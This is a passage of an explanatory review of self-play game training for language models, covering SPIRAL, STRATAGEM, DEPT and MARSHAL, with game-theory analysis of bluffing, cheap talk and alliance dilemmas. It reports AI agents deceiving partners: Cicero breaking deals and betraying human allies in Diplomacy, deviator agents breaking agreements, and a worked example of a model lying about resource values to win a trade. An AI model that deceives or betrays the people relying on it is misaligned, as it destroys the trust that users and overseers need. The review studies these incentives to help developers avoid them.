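# Choosing cooperative, zero-sum or betrayal-rewarding games to train strategic reasoning in language models

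## Three kinds of game and when each pays for a lie

A language model is a program that learns to continue text, first from a very large body of human writing and then, in most current systems, from practice on tasks. Much of that practice is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and training makes behaviour that scores well more likely and behaviour that scores badly less likely. Most of the tasks have been mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, but researchers have also used games, from Tic-Tac-Toe and tiny forms of poker to bargaining, the card game Hanabi and party games such as Werewolf. Some of what a model learns from games carries over to mathematics and science questions it was not trained on.

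All players in Hanabi share one score. In two-player poker, each player wins only what the other loses. In some bargaining and hidden-role games, a player does best by gaining another's trust and then betraying it. The choice among these games matters even to a developer who only wants better reasoning, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior wins, including making false statements.

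### How a model learns from a game

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a set-up that later work has reused. The model receives the state of the game as text, such as a drawing of the board, or a card and the bets so far. It writes out its reasoning and then a move in a fixed format. A program reads the move, updates the game and passes the turn. Scores come only at the end of the game, when the winner gets +1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw.

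In self-play, copies of one model act as all the players. Liu and colleagues use a single set of weights for both players and a prompt that tells the model which player it is, so the model learns from both sides of each game.

The raw score is a poor guide to how well the model played. Moving first in Tic-Tac-Toe is a real help, so a win from that seat deserves less credit than a win from the other. The trainer therefore keeps a running average of results for each seat in each game and subtracts it from the score. The difference is the advantage:

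advantage = result − usual result for that seat

Suppose the player who moves first has been averaging +0.3. A win then has an advantage of +0.7, a draw −0.3 and a loss −1.3. The opponent, who has been averaging −0.3, gets +0.3 for the same draw. A positive advantage makes the training step raise the probability of everything the model wrote as that player, including its reasoning and its moves, and a negative one lowers it. The running average shifts a little after each game, so the advantage for a win shrinks as wins become more common.

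Developers like training a model in games against a copy of itself for two reasons. First, a game produces new positions for as long as the computers run, and its rules determine the score, so people don't have to write or collect problems and answers as they do for ordinary training on checkable problems. Second, the copy improves whenever the model does, whereas a model that trains against a fixed opponent can find a weakness, exploit it and stop learning.

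Skills learned in a game may carry over to other problems if good play requires reasoning that those problems also need. One playthrough printed by Liu and colleagues includes this calculation for a poker player who has the lowest card and faces a bet: calling wins with probability 0 and loses 2 with probability 1, for an expected value of −2, while folding loses 1, so folding is better. Listing the cases and weighting each by its probability can also help with a competition mathematics problem.

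But an end-of-game score cannot single out that habit. *STRATAGEM* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a win strengthens a narrow rule of thumb such as "King beats Queen" just as much as a careful enumeration of cases. Its method has another language model grade the reasoning in a playthrough, then scales the advantage by the grade. The grader looks for abstract concepts, clear structure, and reasoning that deepens and stays coherent from turn to turn, but truthfulness is not one of the criteria. This leaves a related problem that the paper did not set out to solve. When players can send messages and a false one comes before a win, training strengthens the false message along with the arithmetic.

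Whether a false message does tend to come before a win depends on the payoffs.

### The payoffs in symbols

Write R1 and R2 for the final scores of two players. In a zero-sum game,

R1 + R2 = 0

for every way the game can end. In a cooperative game,

R1 = R2

for every way it can end. Mixed-motive games are everything between: the players prefer some outcomes together and quarrel over others. (A game whose scores always add up to some other fixed number is zero-sum in all but name, since subtracting a constant from everybody's score changes nobody's incentives.) These are properties of the scoring rule, and the same pieces and moves can serve under any of them. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, took one bargaining game, Deal or No Deal, and made it cooperative, mixed or zero-sum by changing how much of the other player's score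 counts towards one's own.

In a two-player zero-sum game, any change of outcome that helps one player hurts the other by the same amount. The players never both prefer one outcome to another, so they have nothing to agree on and no agreement to break. When R1 = R2, both players rank all outcomes identically, and a player who misleads the other into a mistake loses as much as the other does. Players are tempted to betray each other only in games between these extremes, where cooperation benefits both players but one of them can do even better by abandoning it.

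Two-player zero-sum games have a further property that made them a favourite of AI research long before language models. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, restate it as the minimax theorem. If x and y are the players' strategies, possibly random ones, and A is the table of payoffs to the player who picks x, then

max over x of min over y of xᵀAy = min over y of max over x of xᵀAy = V

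In a finite two-player zero-sum game, one player can guarantee an average payoff of V whatever the opponent does, and the opponent can hold that player to the same V. A player who uses the strategy that guarantees V doesn't need to believe anything the opponent says, or even work out what kind of player the opponent is.

Training a model only on games of pure conflict conveniently avoids the temptation to betray, but these games are somewhat unrepresentative. When Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 two-player games with random payoffs, very few were close to constant-sum. Most dealings between people also involve both shared and opposing interests, so a model trained this way gets no practice at the ordinary case in which the other party is partly an ally.

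A bluff, such as a big bet on a bad hand, misrepresents one's position to a declared opponent who has no reason to trust it. A lie to a partner is a false message to someone who does have reason to rely on it, because the two share a goal or seem to. For example, a player might tell an ally "I will support your army in Burgundy this turn" when about to attack that army. On a broad definition both are deception, since both aim to leave someone with a false belief, but only the partner was entitled to expect the truth. A betrayal-rewarding game rewards players for violating that expectation.

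### A bluff that harms nobody's trust

Bluffing in poker is closer to arithmetic than to a character flaw, and Kuhn poker, the smallest useful version of the game, shows why. Kuhn solved it by hand in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, and it is one of the three games on which Liu and colleagues trained their models.

The pack has three cards: Jack, Queen and King. Two players, who never speak to each other, each ante 1 and draw a card, and the third card stays hidden. The opener either bets 1 or checks, which means betting nothing. After a check, the responder can bet 1 or also check, in which case the player with the higher card takes the antes. A player who faces a bet can fold and lose the ante, or call by matching the bet, in which case the player with the higher card wins 2 from the other.

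Suppose the opener holds the Queen and checks. The responder has the King or the Jack, with equal chances. A responder with the King should always bet, because the bet sometimes wins an extra chip and never loses one. With the Jack, checking loses for certain, so the only hope is a bet that frightens the Queen into folding. Let b be the probability that the responder bets the Jack. When the Queen holder sees a bet, the chance that a King lies behind it is 1/(1 + b), and the chance of a Jack is b/(1 + b). Calling loses 2 to the King and wins 2 from the Jack, so the expected result of a call is

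(2b − 2)/(1 + b)

and the result of folding is −1. The two are equal when 2b − 2 = −1 − b, which gives b = 1/3.

The responder wants that equality because the opener can exploit a departure in either direction. If the responder bluffs less often than one time in three, the Queen holder can fold to every bet, and the responder's Kings never win the extra chip from a Queen. If the responder bluffs more often, the Queen holder calls every time, and each of those bluffs loses 2 chips instead of the 1 that a check would have lost.

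The responder also does equally well on average by bluffing or checking with the Jack. In one of the optimal strategies in Kuhn's solution, the opener never bets first, always calls with the King, and calls with the Queen a third of the time. Against this strategy, a bluff with the Jack loses 2 if the opener has the King. If the opener has the Queen, the bluff wins 1 two times in three and loses 2 one time in three, for an average of zero. Over both cases, the bluff averages −1, the same as checking, so neither player can gain by changing strategy.

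The opener has many optimal strategies, including the one just described, which contains no bluffs, but the responder's only optimal strategy includes the one-in-three bluff. When both play optimally, the opener loses an average of 1/18 per hand. If the responder's strategies that bet the Jack are removed from Kuhn's payoff matrix, solving the remaining game gives the opener an average gain of 1/18. A responder who never bluffs therefore loses 1/18 per hand on average against best play, instead of winning 1/18.

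Kuhn then varied the stakes. With an ante of a and a bet of s, the indifference condition gives a bluffing rate of s/(2a + s), and once the bet reaches twice the ante, optimal play includes no bluffing. The right amount of bluffing therefore depends on the size of the bet, not on a willingness to deceive people. The opponent also knows the formula, so a Queen holder who sees a bet from an optimal responder can work out that it is a bluff one time in four and decide accordingly.

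### What free messages are worth

A bluff in poker is a bet, and the player loses chips if it fails. By contrast, most of the conversation in negotiation and hidden-role games is what economists call cheap talk, meaning messages that have no direct effect on anyone's payoff and don't commit the speaker to anything.

The standard analysis is *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In its model, a sender knows something that a receiver does not. The sender sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Both are rational, and each knows what the other wants. How much the message can convey depends on how closely their preferences agree.

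Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain the result with a job applicant, Sally, and an employer, Rayco. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low. Rayco thinks the chances are even, and wants to put her in a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding one if it is low. Suppose Sally wants the same match. She gets 2 from the demanding job if her ability is high, 1 from the undemanding job if it is low, and 0 from a mismatch. She tells the truth and Rayco believes her, because a lie would put her in the wrong job.

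If we change one payoff so that the demanding job is worth 2 to Sally even when her ability is low, she will claim high ability either way. Rayco knows this, so her claim carries no information. Rayco therefore gives her the undemanding job, which is its better choice when high and low ability are equally likely. Even if Sally has high ability and is telling the truth, she gets 0 instead of 2, because Rayco can't distinguish her claim from a lie.

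*A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (Crawford, 1998) explains why messages have no effect when players' interests are fully opposed. If the receiver could do better by responding to a message, that response would leave the sender worse off, so the sender would have sent something else. The only stable outcome is what game theorists call babbling, in which the sender's words have no useful connection to the facts and the receiver ignores them. Adding a chat window to a two-player zero-sum game should therefore change nothing, at least between rational players, and a lie should gain the sender nothing.

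Between the extremes, talk survives in a blurred form. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples Sally's ability t lies on a scale, and she would like Rayco to think it is t + b, slightly higher than the truth. To put numbers on it, let t be equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, let Rayco act on its best estimate of t, and let Sally mind only how far that estimate lands from t + b. Precise claims are hopeless, since she would shade every one of them upwards. But suppose she can only report that she is below or above some line x. Rayco's estimates are then x/2 and (1 + x)/2, and for the report to be honest a Sally exactly on the line must be indifferent between them:

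x + b = (1 + 2x)/4, so x = 1/2 − 2b

With b = 0.1, the line falls at 0.3. A Sally at 0.2 would like the estimate to be 0.3, but she can only induce an estimate of 0.15 or 0.65. Because 0.15 is closer to 0.3, she tells the truth. Once b reaches 1/4, no dividing line works and only babbling is possible. So even in a mixed-motive game, some overlap of interests can support honest but vague talk.

Shared interests remove the reason to lie, but they do not guarantee useful speech. Crawford notes that babbling, in which messages carry no information, remains a stable outcome even when preferences are identical. If the listener ignores every message, the speaker has no reason to choose words with care. A cooperative training game could therefore leave a model honest but uninformative.

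The theorem's other limit is that it assumes rational players. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) starts from the Allied feint at Calais before the Normandy landings, which deceived an enemy who had every reason to be suspicious. Its model allows for some players who reason less than fully. Lying to an opponent can then be advantageous, and rational players exploit the others. A language model early in self-play is far from fully rational, so a false message could well win games against a gullible copy of the same model, and training would reinforce the lie. Training would also reduce the gullibility, because the copy that believed the message lost, so messages should drift towards babbling, where they carry no information. Whether they get there before a training run ends is an empirical question.

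### Why the label "zero-sum" does not settle the matter

In two-player games, the scoring rule is a good but imperfect guide to the danger. Zero-sum games teach bluffing at worst, while mixed-motive games call for more caution. Simple Negotiation, one of the training games that Liu and colleagues use, is harder to classify. Two players trade wheat, wood, sheep, brick and gold, and each values the goods differently, so a trade can leave both with a more valuable pile. But the final score is a win, a draw or a loss, so a trade that enriches both cannot raise both scores. The payoffs make the players declared opponents, and a false claim about what one's sheep are worth is therefore a bluff. The same claim reads much like a lie to a trading partner, however, and a model that learns from text might generalise from how the conversation looks as well as from who won. That is a reason to count this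 game as a borderline case.

The rule of thumb fails with three or more players. All the players' scores still add up to zero, but any two players can gain together at the expense of a third, so they have something to agree on.

Hughes and colleagues study this in games small enough to check by hand. In Odd One Out, three players each choose 0 or 1. A player whose choice differs from both of the others takes the whole prize of 1. If all three choose alike, each gets 1/3, so the total is always 1. Suppose the third player always chooses 0. If the other two both choose 1, they get nothing, so they have reason to agree on 0, which gives them 1/3 each. But once one of them is sure that the other will choose 0, that player can switch to 1 and take the whole prize, leaving the partner with nothing. If the players can talk, the game therefore rewards lying to a partner, even though the total is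 fixed. When one player says "I will choose 0" and the partner believes it and chooses 0, the speaker gets 1/3 if the statement is true and 1 if it is false.

Hughes and colleagues call this an alliance dilemma. They write R for the payoff when both allies cooperate, P when both defect, T for defecting on a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector. The pair faces a social dilemma when R is greater than both P and S, and either T exceeds R (greed) or P exceeds S (fear). In Odd One Out with a stubborn third player, R is 1/3, T is 1, and P and S are both 0, so the dilemma comes from greed.

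Such situations are common. The researchers drew 1,000 random symmetric three-player games with a constant total, fixed one player's behaviour at each of eleven settings from always choosing one action to always choosing the other, and checked whether the remaining two faced a dilemma. In 54% of the games, they did for at least one setting. The researchers also trained simple reinforcement learning agents on two of these games, with each agent learning only from its own score. In Odd One Out against the stubborn player, the other two both ended up choosing 1 and scored nothing. In Matching, the odd player out loses and the other two share the prize. The two agents could have scored 1/2 each by jointly opposing the stubborn player, but from almost any starting point they ended up with 1/3 each. These agents had no language and told no lies, but the results show that learning only from their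 own scores pushes agents away from an available alliance.

Diplomacy is a larger game of this kind. Seven players each run a European power on a map with 34 supply centres, and the first to hold 18 wins. Before each turn they talk privately in pairs, then reveal their orders simultaneously, and their private agreements aren't binding. If a win counts as 1 and everything else as 0, the scores always add up to the same total, as in Odd One Out. But the powers start out fairly evenly matched, so no player gets far without allies. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) explains that players need alliances to gain an edge but only individuals win, so mastering the game includes deception and betrayal. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) adds that a deception in Diplomacy has to go undetected to succeed, so the game rewards hiding a lie as well as telling one.

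*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) measures the advantage of breaking agreements in Diplomacy. Its agents used a simple protocol to make agreements about the next turn. When agreements were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that could not, which shows the value of having allies in a game with one winner. The researchers then made agreements non-binding, as in the real rules, and added agents that would agree to a plan but depart from it when that looked better. These deviators won almost three times as often as agents that always kept their word, even with quite simple methods for choosing when to depart.

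The advantage depended on how the other agents behaved. When most of them retaliated against broken agreements, the simple deviators won less often than the faithful agents. A deviator that adapted to such a population did best by breaking agreements very rarely, though it kept a slight edge. Retaliation also hurt the agents that carried it out, so the population of retaliating agents was not completely stable under learning. All of these agents used fixed policies, and the researchers wrote the rule for breaking agreements. The results therefore measure the incentive a learning agent would face, but do not show an agent discovering betrayal by itself.

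Meta built Cicero to play Diplomacy while talking to people in ordinary language, and its developers intended it to be largely honest. *AI Deception* (2023) reports that, in transcripts of its games against humans, Cicero broke deals and turned on allies when the alliance no longer helped it win. Cicero combined a language model with a separate planning system, so its conduct is weak evidence about what self-play would do to a language model alone. It is better evidence that the game encourages betrayal, since Cicero betrayed allies even though its developers had tried to prevent this.

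Werewolf is zero-sum between its two teams, but it also rewards lying to apparent partners. The werewolves pass as villagers, and a villager who hears "I am one of you" has some reason to rely on it, since most of the players who could say it would be telling the truth. This problem does not arise in football or in team video games such as Dota 2, where the sides are fixed and visible. Players there have to coordinate with their teammates, but they always know who their teammates are.

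Two questions are therefore more useful than the name of a game's payoff type for judging whether it rewards lying. Does any player have reason to rely on what another player says, and can that other player score more by letting them down? The table applies these questions to the games discussed so far and to Hanabi, in which players cannot see their own cards and give one another a limited number of hints about them.

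| Game | Payoff type | Players | Free messages | Can a lie to a partner pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-Tac-Toe | Zero-sum | 2 | No | No, there is no partner |
| Kuhn poker | Zero-sum | 2 | No | No, though bluffs pay |
| Simple Negotiation | Zero-sum score on a trading game | 2 | Yes | Borderline: an opponent by score, a trading partner in the text |
| Hanabi | Cooperative | 2 to 5 | No, only rationed hints | No |
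| Deal or No Deal, shared score | Cooperative | 2 | Yes | No |
| Deal or No Deal, own score only | Mixed-motive | 2 | Yes | Yes, for example about which items one values |
| Odd One Out | Constant-sum | 3 | No | Yes, if the players can talk |
| Diplomacy | Constant-sum when only a win counts | 7 | Yes, in private | Yes |
| Werewolf | Zero-sum between two sides, one of them hidden | Varies, always more than 2 | Yes | Yes, to a seeming partner |

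## Pure competition in SPIRAL

Liu and colleagues released SPIRAL in June 2025 and later revised it. They trained their models on the first three games in that table: Tic-Tac-Toe, Kuhn poker and Simple Negotiation. Players cannot talk to each other in the first two, and Simple Negotiation is a borderline case, so the experiment is a fair test of how much reasoning a model can gain from competition with little or no practice at betrayal.

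### The training loop

With three games and two seats in each, SPIRAL keeps six of the running averages described earlier, and all of them start at zero. In each training step, many matches run in parallel, each in a game that the program picks at random. When a match ends, the program takes each seat's result R, updates that seat's average b, and subtracts the new average from the result to get the advantage A:

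b ← αb + (1 − α)R

A = R − b

The optimiser then adjusts the model's weights in proportion to A.

Liu and colleagues set α to 0.95. Suppose the model's average return from the first seat in Tic-Tac-Toe is 0.3, and it then wins a game from that seat. The average rises to 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.335, and the advantage is 1 − 0.335 = 0.665. An old result loses half its weight after about 14 more games in the same seat, so the average follows the model's current strength.

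Self-play needs a separate average for each seat because every match produces a result and its negative. A single average over both seats would stay near zero and provide no correction.

Liu and colleagues tested this by training without the averages. Their summary of the work reports that the model's mathematics score dropped from 35% to 12% at around step 150, and that its reasoning gradually shrank from about 3,500 characters to almost none after 200 steps. The training updates swung wildly in size and then became tiny, which left the model stuck with almost no reasoning. With the averages, the updates stayed steady and the model kept reasoning.

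The settings also leave out a common safeguard, a penalty for drifting from the original model's behaviour. Apart from the required output format, only game results shape what the model learns.

### Gains on mathematics and science

Each run lasted 400 steps with 128 samples of play per step, or 51,200 samples in total. For the smallest model, this took about 25 hours on eight H100 chips. Liu and colleagues then tested the models on eight benchmarks they had not used in training. Six are mathematics tests, from the broad MATH500 to competition papers such as the AIME. The other two are GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. The table gives the average score over the eight benchmarks, in percent.

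| Starting model | Before | After SPIRAL | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 44.5 | +10.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 49.6 | +10.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.9 | +2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 61.8 | +1.4 |

The two models with large gains are base models, which have learned to continue text but have had little training in following instructions or working through problems. The Llama model, which had already been trained to follow instructions, and the DeepSeek model, which had learned to reason by imitating a stronger model, both gained far less. A developer whose model has already had extensive reasoning training should therefore expect a gain closer to the one in the last row than the first. The Qwen results need extra caution because Qwen models can improve at mathematics even when training rewards them at random.

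Training the 4B model on Kuhn poker alone produced most of the gain, with an average of 43.4. Liu and colleagues also trained the same base model to imitate 25,000 winning games that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, had played against itself. This gave an average of 39.7, so practice helped more than copying a stronger player. Reinforcement learning directly on mathematics problems reached 46.0, not far above the 44.5 from games.

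Simple Negotiation, the one game in which players can mislead each other in words, seems to add little. In the first version of the paper, which used a slightly different evaluation, training on negotiation alone gave an average of 40.0, against 41.3 for Tic-Tac-Toe and 41.4 for poker. Tic-Tac-Toe and poker together gave 42.7, and adding negotiation lowered this to 42.3. The 0.4-point drop is too small to show that negotiation did harm, because a single answer on a 30-problem AIME test changes the eight-test average by that much. But there is no sign that leaving out this borderline game would have lowered the average.

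### The choice of opponent

Liu and colleagues also trained the model on Kuhn poker against three fixed opponents: a program that made random legal moves, and the language models Mistral-Small-3 and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite.

Training against the random program failed completely. The program never makes an illegal move, so the learner could win only by following the required format on every turn. A model that gets the format right half the time will finish a three-turn game without an error only one time in eight, and longer games even less often. An opponent that is also a language model, especially a copy of the learner, makes format errors too, so some games produce a winner from the start of training.

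The learner's win rate against Gemini rose from zero at step 16 to 37.5% at step 128 and 62.5% at step 384, but in the revised paper this improvement did not carry over to the eight benchmarks. The model trained against Gemini averaged 33.4 on them and the one trained against Mistral averaged 29.6, both below the untrained model's 34.0. In the first version of the paper, the model trained against Gemini averaged 37.6, up from a starting point of 33.1. Self-play scored higher in both versions.

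These results also suggest that the improvement does not come only from learning a response format. Liu and colleagues propose that games teach the model to reason in a marked section before it answers, and that it reuses this format on mathematics problems. But the models that trained against Mistral and Gemini practised the same format and did not improve as much.

In self-play, the model won between 50% and 52% of its games against a copy from 16 steps earlier. Liu and colleagues take this as confirmation that the opponent improved along with the model. But a model that had stopped improving would also win about half its games against its recent self, so the benchmark scores are better evidence of progress. A later code release, spiral-rl's *SPIRAL-on-Tinker*, lets the model play against a pool of its past versions.

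All of these comparisons are between competitive set-ups, and Liu and colleagues leave cooperative games to future work. SPIRAL can therefore show that self-play against an opponent helps, but not that the benefit comes from having an opponent.

### The reasoning habits that carried over

To find out what the model had learned, Liu and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4.1, to classify its reasoning in 290 poker games and 46,792 attempts at mathematics problems. They compared the model before training, at step 128 and at step 400. GPT-4.1 identified three reasoning habits.

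Expected-value calculation rose from 15% to 78% of the poker games and from 12% to 28% of the mathematics solutions. By the end of training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. Pattern recognition appeared in 35% of the games and 45% of the solutions.

Only the expected-value figures directly show a habit growing in both poker and mathematics. The model breaks problems into cases about equally often in poker (72%) and mathematics (71%), but that could be true even if poker had not taught it to. The researchers also did not suppress a habit to see whether the mathematics score fell. The explanation is plausible, especially for probability problems, but the evidence for it is correlational.

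A habit can also be used badly. In one of the paper's examples of pattern recognition, a poker player holding the Jack thinks that betting might exploit the opponent's tendency to call. This is backwards, because betting with the Jack is a bluff, and bluffs work worst against opponents who call too often.

Feng and colleagues built Stratagem, the grading method described earlier, to stop wins from rewarding bad reasoning like this. They identify two obstacles to transfer. One is domain specificity, which means that the reasoning stays tied to the cards or the board. The other is contextual stasis: the rules of a game stay fixed, whereas each step in a mathematics problem can create a new sub-problem. Their modified advantage is

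A′ = A × φ + 0.2 × ψ

Here φ ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how abstract and well structured the reasoning is, while ψ ranges from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens from turn to turn. GPT-4 grades both, which costs about $100 per training run. If the reasoning in a game is entirely specific to that game, φ is 0, which removes the penalty for losing as well as the reward for winning.

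Using the same three games and 4B base model, Stratagem raised the 2024 AIME score from 10% to 20% and the 2025 AIME score from 3.3% to 13.3%. On the AMC, an easier competition, it scored 60%, compared with 50% for the base model and 45% for Feng and colleagues' own run of SPIRAL. It scored 76% on MATH500, 5 points above SPIRAL.

The math competition tests are small. Each AIME gain comes from three extra correct answers, and the AMC set has only 40 problems. Liu and colleagues had reported 55% on the AMC for SPIRAL with three games, so two runs of much the same method differ by 10 points. The MATH500 result is more reliable because it rests on 500 problems. It suggests that a model rewarded only for winning does not learn some transferable reasoning.

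### What Simple Negotiation rewards

SPIRAL takes its games from TextArena, a library of text-based games for language models. TextArena's *Create a Game* includes a sample prompt for a negotiation game. The prompt lists the player's goods and their value to that player, and includes the instruction to "maximize your total resource value". Players make offers that the other side can accept or deny, and the program picks the winner by comparing the total value of each player's goods.

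That comparison makes the game zero-sum. The player with the more valuable goods wins, whatever the size of the lead, and equal values give a draw. Taken literally, the sample prompt describes a mixed-motive game, but the training signal comes from a zero-sum one.

A trade brings a player closer to winning only if that player gains more from it than the other does, which can't be true of both players at once. If both knew all the values and cared only about the result, neither would accept a trade that helped the other more. A trade can therefore change who is ahead only if someone misjudges it, and a false statement is one way to cause that.

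Suppose wood is worth 10 to player 1 and gold is worth 20, while for player 2 the values are reversed. Player 1 offers two wood for three gold. Player 1 would give up 20 and receive 60, for a gain of 40. Player 2 would give up 30 and receive 40, for a gain of 10. If the two started level, player 1 wins.

Player 2 should refuse this losing offer. But suppose player 1 lies and says that wood is worth 25 to it. Player 1 would then seem to be giving up 50 to receive 60, and the trade would seem to bring each side 10. If player 2 believes this, it has no reason to refuse.

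It is less clear how much room the actual training game left for such lies. The main text of the SPIRAL paper's first version describes two goods, wood and gold, which the players value in opposite ways, while an appendix to the revised version lists five. *Breaking the Impasse* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that SPIRAL simplified the game from five goods to two. With two goods and opposed values, each player can guess which one the other prefers, so only a lie about the strength of that preference is likely to work. The opponent also cannot see the model's private reasoning, so the model would have to put any false claim in the part of its output that the game reads as its move.

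False statements about preferences can help a player in Simple Negotiation if the opponent believes them. Liu and colleagues measured win rates and benchmark scores but did not check whether the players' statements were true, so their results don't show whether the model learned to lie.

### A test with an untrained game of deception

Truth and Deception, a game that Liu and colleagues used only for evaluation, is the closest SPIRAL comes to testing deception. One player knows which of several statements is true and tries to mislead the other, who asks questions and then has to pick the true one. The guesser knows that the other player is an opponent, so the false statements are bluffs rather than lies to a partner.

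Before training, the 4B base model won 49.6% of its games against Gemini-2.0-Flash. After training on several games, it won 84.0%. At first sight, competitive self-play seems to have made the model much better at deception.

The comparisons suggest that most of the improvement does not require practice in misleading people. A model trained only on Tic-Tac-Toe, which involves no conversation, won 79.9% of the games, and an instruction-tuned model with no game training won 75.5%. A simpler explanation is that base models often break the required format or lose track of a conversation, and a model that stops doing so will win more games of almost any kind.

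At most, the other games account for the gap between 79.9% and 84.0%. With 512 games per model, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eleven.

The win rate also mixes the two roles, because Liu and colleagues randomised who started each game and reported a single average. If the model played each role equally often, it could have reached 84.0% by winning every game as guesser and 68% as deceiver, or the reverse. The base model's 49.6% could come from nearly any combination. The increase could therefore come entirely from better questioning, which is the skill a developer would want. A separate win rate for the deceiver would have been much more informative.

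When the single-game models played each other at Truth and Deception, the negotiation model won 55.8% of its games, the Tic-Tac-Toe model 48.7% and the poker model 45.4%. The modest difference is weak evidence that practice with messages matters, and these figures don't separate the roles either.

### When self-play stalls

Wang and colleagues found that SPIRAL's method works less well in games that depend on conversation. They trained models on three such games, with the same scoring as SPIRAL: the five-good version of Simple Negotiation; Two Dollar, in which players split a sum of money under secret instructions; and Don't Say It, in which each player tries to trick the other into saying a secret word.

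In the negotiation game, a 4B model trained with SPIRAL learned the rules and played longer games, but its win rate against a fixed Gemini opponent declined. Wang and colleagues call this an evolution impasse and trace it to the advantage formula. Once nearly all self-play games end the same way, the running average b settles on that result and the advantage R − b approaches zero, which leaves the model with nothing to learn from even if it plays poorly. For example, R and b are both 0 if every game is a draw, and both 1 for the first player if that player always wins.

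They measure the variety of results with

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃) / log 3

where the three probabilities are those of a win, a draw and a loss. H is 1 when all three are equally common and 0 when every game ends alike. Under SPIRAL it soon fell almost to zero.

Their remedy, dual-scale evolutionary policy training (DEPT), keeps a fast and a slow running average for each seat. When the two agree and H is low, DEPT treats learning as stalled, so it raises the baseline for the most common result and lowers it for the others. Suppose 95% of games are draws, wins and losses split the rest, and the averages have ranged between −0.4 and 0.4 over the run but are now at zero. A draw then gets an advantage of about −0.36 instead of 0, and a win gets about 1.36 instead of 1. This moves the model away from its usual play and towards the unusual play that won.

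On negotiation, the 4B model won an average of 32.35% of its games against three stronger opponents when trained with DEPT, and 16.84% when trained with SPIRAL. Draws don't count as wins. SPIRAL's performance had fallen so far by the end of training that Wang and colleagues used its best earlier checkpoint for the comparison.

The average score on the eight reasoning benchmarks also rose, from 31.07 for the base model to 34.73 with SPIRAL and 38.68 with DEPT. SPIRAL gained less than 4 points here, compared with more than 10 in the original experiment. The evaluations differ somewhat, but these results give no reason to think that competitive games with conversation teach more transferable reasoning than those without it.

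The impasse may even protect honesty, because a model that has stopped learning to negotiate has also stopped learning to lie. Wang and colleagues give "nuanced persuasion or deception" as examples of effective strategies that stalled training fails to explore. They also say that success in the negotiation game requires building cooperative rapport, although the scoring makes the players opponents. DEPT reinforces rare wins regardless of how the model achieved them. In the example above, a win that came from a false claim to a trusting trader would get the same advantage of 1.36 as an honest win.

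## Cooperative and competitive games compared in MARSHAL

In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared training on competitive and cooperative games, which SPIRAL had not done. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B on Tic-Tac-Toe, Kuhn poker and Mini Hanabi, a two-player version of Hanabi with eight cards. A fourth model, the generalist, trained on all three games.

The three specialists had the same starting point, training method and budget of 200 steps of 128 playthroughs, so they differ only in the game they trained on. The generalist used 128 playthroughs from each game in every step, three times as many as a specialist, so any lead it has could come from more practice as well as from variety. Qwen3-4B had already learned to reason before this training, unlike the base models that gained 10 points in SPIRAL.

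### Credit for each turn and each role

MARSHAL builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method in which a model makes many attempts at a task. Each attempt's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the spread of the scores. Yuan and colleagues changed this rule in two ways.

The first change concerns turns. SPIRAL gives every move in a game the same credit, based on the final result. Hanabi, however, pays out during play, with a point to both players whenever either one plays a correct card, and a move made after a point was scored cannot have helped to score it. MARSHAL therefore credits each turn only with the rewards from that turn onward. If r_k is the reward at turn k and the game lasts K turns,

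R_k = r_k + r_(k+1) + … + r_K

A_k = R_k − average of all these sums

The order of the two steps matters. Suppose every game lasts three turns and ends in a win worth 1. Since every game has the same result, no move deserves extra credit. Summing the rewards from each turn onward gives 1, 1 and 1, and subtracting their average of 1 makes every advantage 0. Earlier versions of GRPO first subtract the average reward per turn, 1/3, and then sum. Before any scaling, that would give the three turns advantages of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, so training would strengthen the later moves for no reason.

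A weakness of MARSHAL's rule is that it uses one average for all turns, so late turns in Hanabi, when few points remain, tend to fall below the average even when the model plays them well.

The second change is to compute the average separately for each role, much as SPIRAL does for each seat. This matters less in Hanabi because both players get similar results. Without separate averages, the Hanabi specialist's score in Mini Hanabi fell only from 55.6% to 52.5% of the maximum.

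The rewards come mostly from the games themselves. In Kuhn poker, the reward is the number of chips won or lost, up to 2. Mini Hanabi gives up to 4 points. Yuan and colleagues doubled the Tic-Tac-Toe result to +2 or −2, so that the best and worst results are 4 points apart in every game. A player loses 10 points for an invalid move, which also ends the game. A valid move earns 0.05, plus a bonus for brevity that starts at 0.5 and shrinks to zero at 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words).

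### Scores alone and in teams

Yuan and colleagues tested the models on five sets of mathematics problems, the science and technology part of the MMLU exam, and GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question version of GPQA. Each model first worked alone, then played every role in two systems where copies of a model exchange messages before answering. In Multi-Agent Debate, one copy argues for an answer, another argues against it, and a third decides. In AutoGen, one copy works on the problem and another responds in place of the user. The table gives the average over the seven tests, in percent.

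| Model | Alone | Debate | AutoGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no game training | 60.74 | 72.45 | 79.14 |
| SPIRAL | 63.75 | 73.41 | 80.05 |
| Tic-Tac-Toe specialist | 63.54 | 75.01 | 80.15 |
| Kuhn poker specialist | 61.38 | 74.54 | 81.54 |
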